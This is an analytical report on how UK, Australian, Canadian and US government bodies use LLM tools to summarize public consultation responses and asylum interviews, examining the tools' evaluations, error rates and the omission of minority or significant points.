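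Scottish Government staff read every free-text answer twice, first to check for personal details before sending the answers to i.AI, and again during the review. Officials also held two events with 71 practitioners who aren't healthcare professionals, the group the proposals would affect most. At least one person would have read the island nurse's answer, and she might also have written to the minister.

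### Using Consult without reading every answer

The press release announcing the Scottish results said that Consult would soon be used on major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". Officials would still review the themes and use a dashboard to check how the tool had sorted the answers. On the same day, DSIT published its transparency record, which acknowledged legal concerns about "preserving the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered" and said DSIT was working with lawyers on them. A department can more easily argue that it met the Gunning principles if staff have read every response.

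The first large example was a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses to 73 questions, and its staff used Consult to help find themes in the open-text answers. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in that time. Reading all 50,000 responses at that pace would take around 320 hours, even if each contained only one answer, so the experts can't have checked more than a small share.

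The release, which MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) dates to 16 October, also compared Consult with two groups of human experts. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. A third human group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would have matched at least one of them on between 55% and 78% of the answers, depending on how the disagreements overlapped. Consult's 83% is still higher, but its real lead may be much smaller than the gap between 83% and 55%. The F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison, were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups, and 0.74 between the groups.

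Who read a response depended on its format. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups that hadn't followed the questionnaire. About 96% of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns run by organizations such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, and only 1,605 came through the official online form. For many open questions, the published summary lists the top five themes with percentages. On one question, 361 people explained what outcome they wanted from the water system. The fifth theme listed had 9% of the answers, or about 32 people, so a point made by 25 people would not appear.

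Ranking by frequency also favors whoever can generate the most responses, which matters more now that an LLM can write them. Chris Schmitz, who led the study of AI-driven surges in government services, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that the real challenge was to stop people from gaming the process. He suggested letting each citizen say one thing. That would limit flooding, but a point raised by few people would still rank low.

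Outside researchers can't easily repeat the water comparison because they would need the submissions. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025) reproduces an October 2025 answer in which an environment minister said that publishing them was a decision for the Commission.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), published in August, reports the largest test so far, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about reforming disability benefits. In that test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. The results were better than Scotland's, as the table shows.

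| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, reviewers with each other | Identical labels, Consult and reviewer | Identical labels, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier evaluation) | 60% | 62% (earlier evaluation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 83% (one or both groups) | 55% |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% | 65% |

i.AI concluded that on the benefits consultation Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. However, both reviewers had started from Consult's labels, and this alone can produce the result. Suppose Consult assigns A and B. The first reviewer adds C, and the second removes B. Consult's F1 score is 0.8 with the first reviewer and 0.67 with the second, but the reviewers score only 0.5 with each other, because their edits went in different directions. Any common starting point, even a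 poor one, tends to look closer to both people than they are to each other.

The two scores also come from different phases. i.AI first measured agreement between reviewers on 1,000 answers per question. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and a single reviewer checked up to 5,000 more answers per question, which produced the score of 0.82. Scores on a separate set of answers, submitted through a campaign website, suggest that the phase can matter a lot. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 for agreement with the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86 with one reviewer. Better themes may explain part of that increase, but the tool is unlikely to have become twice as good. The score seems to depend heavily on who checks the answers and which list of themes they use.

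Consult did about equally well on answers from people who reported a disability (an F1 score of 0.819) and people who didn't (0.815). After the consultation closed, reviewers checked 200 more answers per question, and the score held up at 0.85. But omissions were again the main error, and they made up a larger share of errors than in Scotland. Reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times. i.AI also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question when it compared the rankings, since small changes in their counts could move them many places. This makes sense for measuring movement at the top, but it means the ranking test doesn't measure how Consult handled rare themes.

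In this version, Consult could no longer choose "Other". Only the human reviewers had the equivalent option, "None of the above", and they used it for 4.5% of answers, or roughly 3,200. i.AI took the low figure as a sign that no common theme was missing, which is reasonable. But reviewers can use the option only on answers they read. If staff read only a sample of the answers this version sorts, an answer that fits no listed theme will get the wrong theme or none, and nobody will notice unless it is in the sample. A department could reduce this risk with little extra work by having staff read every answer that the tool left without a theme.

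The Department for Transport has its own tool, which assigns a theme only when most of several LLMs agree, and staff review all the themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the Alan Turing Institute, which helped to build the tool, found it less accurate for certain demographic groups. The institute stressed human review of the themes as a safeguard, and expected it to catch nearly all the *main* themes.

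Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, attached a word-for-word quotation to every topic that their system found in 4,322 submissions about a proposed EU consumer law. Like page references in a summary, the quotations help a reader catch topics that the submissions don't support, but not points that the system missed. *When Models Disagree* (2026) studies how themes vary between models and between instructions. Staff could use the same idea to look for missed points, by running the first stage with three models and looking closely at any theme that only one of them found.

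Consult's rollout has been slower than the May 2025 announcement suggested. In September 2026 its official page, Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, told civil servants that the team couldn't take on new consultations, was testing the tool on a small number of live ones, and planned a wider rollout in 2027. The page still gave only the results from Scotland, where staff had read every response.

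## Public submissions summarized in Australia, Canada and the United States

Consult produces a table of counts, which staff can correct one label at a time. Many officials would rather have a page of prose explaining the arguments in the submissions. Prose is harder to check, because a reviewer who doubts a paragraph has no list of labels to compare it with. In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator tested LLM-written prose against its own staff's. Two years later, Canada's government published a report, partly written by LLMs, on what the public had told it about AI.

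### Five submissions, scored blind

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) hired Amazon Web Services to test AI summaries of five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The trial ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024. The team tried several models and chose Llama2-70B, which Meta had released in 2023. According to a news report quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log, the team instructed the model to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to give page references and context. ASIC staff summarized the same submissions.

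Five other ASIC employees scored both sets without being told that a machine had written any of the summaries. The criteria were coherence, length, and how well each summary identified references to ASIC, references to regulation, and recommendations. The staff summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the LLM's earned 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The LLM did worse on every criterion. The blinding was imperfect, because three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, and their suspicion may have made them mark more harshly.

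The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reprinted many of the assessors' comments. Several describe omissions. One summary left out much of a submission's discussion of ASIC, including a passage headed "corporate regulator", and another missed the submission's central point. The LLM also made unsupported statements, as when it supplied analysis that wasn't in a submission. That submission didn't mention ASIC, which the human summary noted. In another case the LLM made a framing error by opening with a minor recommendation about government procurement. It also listed recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own.

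The assessors thought AI summaries might create work, since someone would have to check them and the originals sometimes presented the information better. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the output "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". This understated the problem, because AWS's draft report, which ASIC released later, noted that some of the summaries contained incorrect information. ASIC discontinued the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*.

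The scores are weak evidence about current LLMs. The team spent only one week improving the model and its instructions, five submissions is a small sample, and AWS noted that better models came out during the trial. The design is still useful because staff did their normal job on the same files as the model, and the scorers had no reason to favor either side unless they guessed which summaries were the model's.

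Nobody appears to have repeated the ASIC trial on public submissions with a model from 2025 or 2026. The water industry test compared Consult with human teams, but on theme labels rather than written summaries. A current model would very probably score well above 47%. Whether it would beat ASIC's staff is unknown, but a regulator could test this in a few weeks.

### Canada's four models and 90% success rate

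In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on its next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organizations sent about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, and a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports. In December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that an internal AI platform was translating and summarizing the comments, as Karadeglija (2025) reported in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Karadeglija that finding themes and detecting letter-writing campaigns were valid uses of AI, but worried that a system might handle polished industry submissions differently from passionate ones by people afraid for their jobs.

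The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published its summary in early February 2026. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) briefly describes the method. ISED ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that analyzes keywords, topics and sentiment, and through its own "classification pipeline". The pipeline used four LLMs to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. ISED doesn't explain which model did which step, or whether the models checked one another, as they do in the UK transport department's tool. The pipeline also produced high-level summaries, and ISED paraphrased or copied parts of these into the published report.

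Human reviewers checked the work at several stages. According to ISED, they ensured "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning responses to specific categories. At that rate, up to 6,460 answers could be in the wrong category. Errors spread evenly would hardly affect the largest themes, but unusual answers are probably the hardest to categorize, so they may make up a disproportionate share of the errors. The figure also doesn't measure whether the prose that the pipeline wrote from the categories is faithful.

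Outside researchers who advised ISED on the method suggested using the task force reports to help find "meaningful minority opinions" among the public's answers. This seems a good idea, since an expert's report can show that a point made by only a few people is important. The published summary doesn't identify any opinion that ISED found this way.

ISED published the raw answers, without names, along with all 32 expert reports, something the UK has not done for the water review. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost warned in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the remaining details about jobs and employers could still identify people. But publication let outsiders check the summary against its source, and several did so within weeks.

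### Checking the Canadian summary

Michael Geist (2026), also a law professor at Ottawa, focused on the expert reports in *An Illusion of Consensus*. He gave all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with the official summary. He concluded that the summary had softened blunt advice into balanced language. For instance, experts agreed that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, but some wanted regulation quickly while others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The official summary left out most of this disagreement.

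Geist found, for example, that some experts considered grants counterproductive because they shield companies from market discipline. The official summary's pages on the expert reports mention grants only as one of the targeted investments that reports recommended, so a minister who read those pages would not learn that experts disagreed about grants.

Geist's method has a weakness, because he compared ISED's machine-written summaries with his own machine-written ones, and he had asked for disagreements. ISED hasn't published its instructions. If it asked its models only for common themes, they would leave out disagreements even if nobody wanted to hide them. Geist also overstates his case a little. He writes that the summary doesn't reflect the experts' complaints about slow procurement, but it does mention bureaucratic obstacles and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". It does, however,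 leave out the warning that Canada's slowness may already be hurting the country.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa examines how calls for regulation change between the body of the consultation report and its conclusion. In the body, respondents want "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, strict rules with penalties. The conclusion mentions "regulatory clarity" and a "general consensus" in favor of certification standards, audits and AI literacy, which Scassa considers close to self-regulation. It keeps one demand for strict liability laws, in a sentence about security. She thinks the consensus conveniently matches the direction the government was probably taking anyway. She does not attribute this to the AI models, since people also spin information, but she warns that describing a technical process can make the result seem more objective than it is.

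The report doesn't give the share of respondents who held any particular view. The technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. It searched the published answers for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries, language about harms in 34.6% and language about productivity in 21%. BetaKit suggested that productivity might matter less to Canadians than the official report implied by putting AI adoption second. That inference is weak because ISED's headings follow the order of its questionnaire.

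Keyword counts are crude in other ways. A respondent who thinks ethical worries about AI are overblown still adds to the count for ethical harms. One of the government's questions asked how to keep research "ethically grounded", which must have encouraged people to use the word. But anyone with the dataset can repeat BetaKit's count and improve the word lists. As Attard-Frost pointed out, ISED didn't publish its prompts, its thresholds or the procedure its reviewers followed, so nobody outside the government can repeat its analysis.

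Solomon defended the process on 5 February before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2026). Luc Thériault, an opposition MP, asked how the government could know that anonymous submissions came from real people and not from an LLM. He also cited an open letter in which 160 academics, lawyers and organizations criticized the consultation. Solomon replied that the analysis had taken eight days with AI and would have taken eight to ten months without it. He said that he and his team had read the experts' reports themselves, that the AI summaries "were not determinative", and that anyone could read the public's answers online.

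He didn't explain how the department would recognize machine-written submissions, and he didn't claim that anyone had read all 64,600 answers. For most of them, his team probably saw only the pipeline's output. When BetaKit later asked his office how the government had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but didn't address the weighting.

The government launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026). Solomon had already used that phrase for the strategy's core principle at the February hearing. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* observed that the official takeaways also echoed much of what he and Prime Minister Mark Carney had advocated before the consultation. This makes it hard to tell whether the public's answers changed anything, but people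 had the same complaint about consultations long before LLMs.

### Measuring what happens to minority views

The Canadian critics could show that particular disagreements had become less visible, but not how often this happens. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tries to measure that frequency. The researchers wrote ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, and recruited 300 Americans to answer each one. Five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these 3,000 opinions.

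Another 4,500 people rated the summaries. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking. The dataset, DeliberationBank, contains no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether an LLM summarizes better or worse than a civil servant.

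The researchers wanted to score far more summaries than people could rate, so they trained a small language model to predict people's ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM they tried as a judge. They used the trained judge to score summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores ranged only from 0.55, for a very small model, to 0.62, for GPT-5 mini.

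To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every LLM's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The judge's scale converts a range of eight points to a range from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale.

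People can be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used software to find answers that differed in meaning from their neighbors. One argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Another came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The summaries represented these answers less well too, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. For answers picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The people identified by the software overlapped by less than 10% with those who felt outnumbered. Those who felt outnumbered often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, for example by wanting more data before judging the tariffs.

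These gaps are small, and the judge may exaggerate them. It was trained on typical ratings, so it could be worse at recognizing an unusual opinion even when the summary includes it. An average also doesn't show whether summaries blur every unusual opinion slightly or drop a few completely. Dropping them is much worse for an official who needs the one rare point. A person condensing 1,000 answers into a page would also leave out the kombucha, and should if the page is meant to describe public opinion.

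Batch size is another concern. Scores improved as the LLMs received more opinions, but leveled off at about 100. Canada received nearly 2,500 answers to each question.

### The comment that a US agency has to answer

In the United States, one unusual comment can decide whether a regulation survives. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and consider them before making the rule final. Courts also require agencies to respond to significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court said a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, is relevant to the decision and would require a change in the proposal. The number of people who make the point doesn't matter, so an agency can answer a thousand copies of one letter with a single reply but must reply separately to one person who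 finds a mistake in its calculations.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five of the nine Supreme Court justices put a national rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not properly answered a point raised in public comments. The rule was meant to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state lines, and the agency had worked out the limits for 23 states together. Some commenters warned that the calculation might change if some of those states dropped out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought they had barely raised this point, in which case a few sentences in a very large file were enough to put the rule on hold.

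In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on an AI tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The tool would scan about 200,000 federal regulations for ones the law no longer required. DOGE estimated in a presentation that about 100,000 could be eliminated, with software doing most of the work and staff giving some feedback, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory 'Delete' List*. The aim was to halve the number of regulations by January 2026. The tool had already misread the law, as Rob Thubron reported in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. That fault would be serious in a tool for handling public comments, since an agency can't judge whether a comment is significant without understanding what the law requires.

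Agencies usually have to invite comments before repealing a rule, so a plan like this would bring in many comments. DOGE promised in its presentation that the tool could "analyze & respond to 100,000+" comments in a fraction of the usual time, and that policy and legal teams would make all the decisions. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the statement about who makes the decisions a "sage warning", and wondered whether agencies would heed it and how courts would react to the AI's role.

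Suppose an agency proposes to repeal a safety rule for ladders and receives 100,000 comments, of which 95,000 come from two letter-writing campaigns. An LLM reports every theme that appears in at least 1% of the comments, or 1,000 of them. Only one commenter, an engineer, writes that the agency's injury figures leave out half the country's hospitals. Her comment is 0.001% of the total, so the summary omits her point even though the agency has to answer it. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% would still leave it out, because nine other people would have to make the same point.

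Counting is more useful at the start, when software can group identical letters so that staff read one copy of each. That leaves 5,000 individual comments, which five people could read in about two weeks at five minutes per comment, without a summary. Grouping works less well when campaigns use LLMs to give every supporter a differently worded letter.

If there are still too many comments to read, staff could use an LLM to check whether each one raises a point that would change the rule if true. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 comments do. A screen that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would leave staff a manageable number to read, about 2,200, but it would miss ten. Some of the ten may repeat points that other comments make, but missing any of the rest could be grounds for a lawsuit. The agency would have to check a sample of the unflagged comments to estimate how many significant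 ones it was missing, and the sample would need to be large because they are so rare.

Drafting the replies with an LLM carries a similar risk. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, lists responding to public comments among the ways agencies might use generative AI. A reply that acknowledges "concerns about injury data" would address the theme but not the engineer's question about the missing hospitals. She can check this because agencies publish their responses with the final rule. Most comments are also public, so a ladder manufacturer or a safety group can look for points the agency overlooked.

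It is unclear how far agencies had adopted such tools by autumn 2026. None appears to have published a test of LLM comment-reading as detailed as i.AI's evaluations of Consult, and no court appears to have overturned a rule because an LLM read the comments. A challenger might struggle to find out whether an LLM had read them, since she could rarely question the officials. But she wouldn't need to know, because a court can set the rule aside if the agency never answered a significant comment of hers, whether a person or an LLM read the comments.

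## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses an LLM to summarize interviews in which asylum applicants explain why they can't safely go home. A caseworker decides whether to grant asylum based on the interview and any documents the applicant has. Many applicants have few documents, so the interview is often most of the evidence.

The Home Office uses two AI tools for asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that finds and summarizes the department's own notes on conditions in particular countries. Both run on GPT-4o, the model used in Consult's Scottish trial, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group is a British digital rights organization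 that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

An error in the interview summary can affect what a caseworker looks up in the policy search tool. If the summary leaves out that the applicant belongs to a minority clan, a caseworker who relies on it may never search for attacks on that clan.

The Home Office wanted to save reading time because it had a long queue of asylum cases. At the end of 2024, 90,686 were awaiting a first decision, according to Context's May 2025 news report *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*.

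### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of the summary tool in two of its decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available. The trial had two eight-week phases, in May and June and in September and October 2024. Sixty caseworkers received summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and in each phase 15 others worked without them. Over both phases, the caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

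On average, caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Caseworkers reported the times themselves, and the comparison group was so small that a few slow readers could explain part of the difference.

The Home Office also surveyed the caseworkers who had used summaries. Twenty-six of the 60 replied after the first phase. Only six of the 45 replied after the second, so the analysts left those answers out. The published percentages therefore describe 26 people. About 20 of them said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 17 wanted to go on using the tool. Eleven thought it gave them the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in what it told them. (Context reported that fewer than half of the caseworkers said the tool gave them the *correct* information,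 but the 42% figure is about the amount.)

The summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit this later. Some caseworkers told interviewers that they had saved little time because of this, presumably since they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to confirm.

### How screening limited the pilot

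Technical specialists at the Home Office reviewed all the summaries before caseworkers used any of them. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way, without a summary.

Keeping summaries that specialists considered bad out of the pilot was a sensible precaution, since the applicants were real, but it changed what the pilot could measure. Assessors sampled decisions made with and without summaries and found that a similar share of each passed the department's quality check. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality". But the pilot compared working without a summary to working with one that an expert had already approved, and caseworkers today get approved summaries only if someone still checks them.

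Removing bad summaries before comparing the groups could hide a drop in decision quality. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that 52% of decisions in 2024 met the Home Office's own standards. Suppose, using invented figures, that 9% of summaries are bad, and that a bad summary cuts this share to 32% while a good one leaves it unchanged. If caseworkers use all the summaries, the overall share falls to about 50%. If the analysts remove the bad ones, the share is 52% in both groups, and they correctly report no difference.

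The pilot would probably have failed to detect the drop even without screening. If assessors had checked all 334 decisions in one group and all 95 in the other, chance could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in either direction. They checked only a sample, so the margin was wider.

The other evidence on influence came from 11 interviews, in which no caseworker felt that the summary had affected a decision. This is weak evidence, because although a caseworker can perhaps tell when a sentence in a summary has swayed her, she can't tell when her decision was affected by a fact the summary left out.

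The Home Office called the pilots small-scale, noted that the two units weren't representative, and said the numbers were too small to test whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and evaluating the tool fully after deployment.

### The rollout in April 2026

The Home Office had planned to roll out the summary tool in January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, a trade press report from August 2025. The launch was delayed until April. A week before it, a member of Parliament asked about benchmarking and error rates. The Home Office's answer, *Asylum* of 20 April, repeated the figures from the 2024 pilot, so the department apparently had no newer test it was willing to publish.

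Another question, on 24 April, asked what the department was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, replied four days later in the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026) that the tool had become operational on 27 April. He said that caseworkers had to read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks covered whether they had considered every document submitted. He wrote that the arrangements for evaluating the summaries and collecting feedback were "being set out".

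Norris did not mention anyone checking individual summaries before use, although the question was about this and specialists had done it in the pilot. Continuing those checks would have been hard, because a specialist has to read the transcript to find an omission, which the pilot suggests takes over an hour. The tool saves 23 minutes, so screening every summary properly would take about three times as much staff time as the summaries save.

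### What 203 checks can show

Between April and July 2026, Home Office subject matter experts checked 203 of the summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Failed or flagged summaries went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The results became public through freedom of information replies. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter post of 23 October, links to the disclosure and quotes from it.

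According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group converted these counts into failure rates of 22% and 15% of the sample and called them significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The three figures measure somewhat different things.

| Check | Summaries checked | What counted as a failure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
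| Pilot screening, 2024 | All produced | Inaccurate or missing information | 9% |
| First review, 2026 | 203 | Not useful for orientation, or low score for consistency | 45 (22%) |
| Second review, 2026 | 56 of the 203 | Unclear | 30 (15% of the 203) |

In the pilot screening, missing information alone could cause a summary to fail, and it is doubtful that it still can. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the tool has got worse, but it does suggest that the failure rate can exceed 9%.

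More than half of the doubtful summaries failed the second review, which counts against the tool. But the second reviewers cleared 26 of them. If all 45 summaries that failed the first review went to the second, at least 15 of those 26 had failed the first time. So Home Office experts disagree fairly often about whether a summary is acceptable, and their judgments are an uncertain standard for measuring the tool.

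A sample of 203 gives only a rough estimate. If the experts picked the summaries at random, the usual formula for a 95% interval puts the first-review failure rate for all summaries between about 17% and 28%. Even the low end is nearly twice the pilot's figure. For the second review, 30 out of 203, the interval is about 11% to 20%. The unexplained 19 add some further doubt. If all of them were failures, the first-review rate would be 32%. (The second review covered 11 more summaries than had failed the first, so 11 of the 19 may simply be ones that reviewers flagged without failing them.)

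These intervals account only for random sampling error. The Home Office has not published how its experts chose the 203 summaries. If they concentrated on long or difficult interviews, the true rate is probably below 22%. If they mostly chose short interviews by experienced interviewers, it is probably higher. If many of the summaries came from a few offices, the interval should be wider, because summaries of similar interviews tend to have similar errors. The counts of 45 and 203 alone are not enough to correct for these effects.

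The sample's failure rate may be slightly inflated if it included summaries that caseworkers had reported as bad. According to Illingworth, the dedicated inbox for these reports received seven in four months. Even if all seven were in the sample and failed, the remaining 196 summaries would still have a failure rate of 19%.

Open Rights Group emphasizes that the experts checked just 0.3% of summaries. The figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases, or four months at an average of 17,515 a month. That estimate is probably too high, because the tool was in use for only the last four days of April. Three months and a few days would give about 55,000 cases and a share of nearly 0.4%, which still assumes that every case the department handled had a new summary.

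A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the failure rate about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. But the small share checked matters a great deal for protecting applicants, because caseworkers received the other 99.6% or so with no expert check. On the lower estimate of 55,000 cases, and if the sample was random, between about 9,000 and 16,000 of those unchecked summaries would have failed a first review. Caseworkers sent in only seven reports, perhaps because most of the failings were minor, or because they didn't notice them or didn't bother to report them.

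### How a summary can pass with facts missing

The experts score each summary on a form with five criteria. In the September 2026 disclosure that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office explained that a summary fails if experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which means agreement with the facts in the transcript.

Experts score relevance, another of the five criteria, based on whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. It is the closest thing on the form to a measure of coverage, but according to the Home Office's description, a low score can't make a summary fail.

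In an invented interview, a man explains that police arrested him at a demonstration, held him for two days and released him. Near the end he mentions that a neighbor has since phoned to say the police came back with a warrant. The summary correctly describes the demonstration, arrest and release but omits the phone call. An expert gives it full marks for consistency and a low score for relevance. She still ticks "useful" because it is a decent guide to the case, and the summary passes. A caseworker who relies on it may conclude that the police lost interest in the man two years ago.

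An expert could also decide that a summary without the warrant is useless for orientation, and fail it. The Home Office hasn't said how its experts treat such cases, so both the 45 failures and the 139 passes may include summaries with omissions, and nobody outside the department can tell how many. Readers can therefore learn very little from the failure rate about how often the tool drops an important fact.

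The experts have presumably already scored relevance, so the Home Office could publish the distribution of scores with little effort. The distribution would be more informative than the pass rate.

A newer model might reduce the failures without solving this problem. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and models have improved considerably since then. When Illingworth tested four current chatbots on health questions in October 2026, he no longer found the errors, but he still found omissions. His test was informal and on a different subject, but the result fits the Consult trials, where most corrections were for omissions.

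### The policy search tool

The Home Office piloted Asylum Policy Search in two other units between October and December 2024. Fifty caseworkers with the tool logged 270 cases, and 30 without it logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of queries. Of the 39 people who answered the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. Just over half wanted to keep it, a smaller share than for the summary tool, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly.

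This tool is easier to check than an interview summary in one respect. Caseworkers must open the full country note behind an answer, and the Home Office publishes its country policy notes, so a lawyer who doubts a claim about a country can look it up, whereas interview transcripts are private. But an error about a country can affect every applicant from there, while a bad interview summary affects one person.

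All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since July 2025. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed the testing had stopped by August. Open Rights Group found no continuing quality control of the tool's text. If the Home Office changes the model or the country notes, nobody will routinely check whether the answers are still right.

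### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers defend the summary tool by saying that caseworkers still read all the evidence, so the summary only orients them, and that the tool saves 23 minutes per case. The department designed it so that a caseworker can't use it to decide a claim, in the sense that it doesn't recommend an outcome.

Illingworth argues that the two claims undermine each other. The pilot measured the 23-minute saving in the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, so he argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. If caseworkers still read the whole transcript, they should need as long as before, plus the time to read the summary.

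This argument is strong but goes a little too far. People read faster when they already know what a document is about. A caseworker who interviewed the applicant some weeks earlier may need only a reminder, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Reviewing a 50-page transcript of 15,000 words in 72 minutes means reading about 210 words a minute, and reviewing it in 49 minutes means reading about 310. The second speed is quick for careful reading but not impossible, and many transcripts are shorter.

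Some of the caseworkers' remarks support Illingworth, however. Those who said they saved little time blamed the missing references, which suggests that people who went back to the transcript lost most of the time they had saved. The saving probably comes partly from faster reading and partly from skipped pages, in proportions that vary by caseworker.

The Home Office could find out whether caseworkers with summaries read the whole transcript by checking a few hundred cases, if its software records which pages they open and for how long. The pilot relied on what caseworkers wrote in a log. Even a caseworker who reads every page may read differently after seeing a summary, as the Scottish reviewers may have done when they saw boxes that Consult had already ticked.

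Critics had objected to the human safeguard before the rollout. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove told Context in 2025 that having a human in the loop doesn't remove the risk if the human decides from an inaccurate summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026) similarly argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that a caseworker's sign-off doesn't undo the filtering that comes before it. The Home Office's instruction to read everything is a good answer to both objections wherever caseworkers follow it. Caseworkers have the transcript and the authority to disagree with the summary, but they may lack the time to check it.

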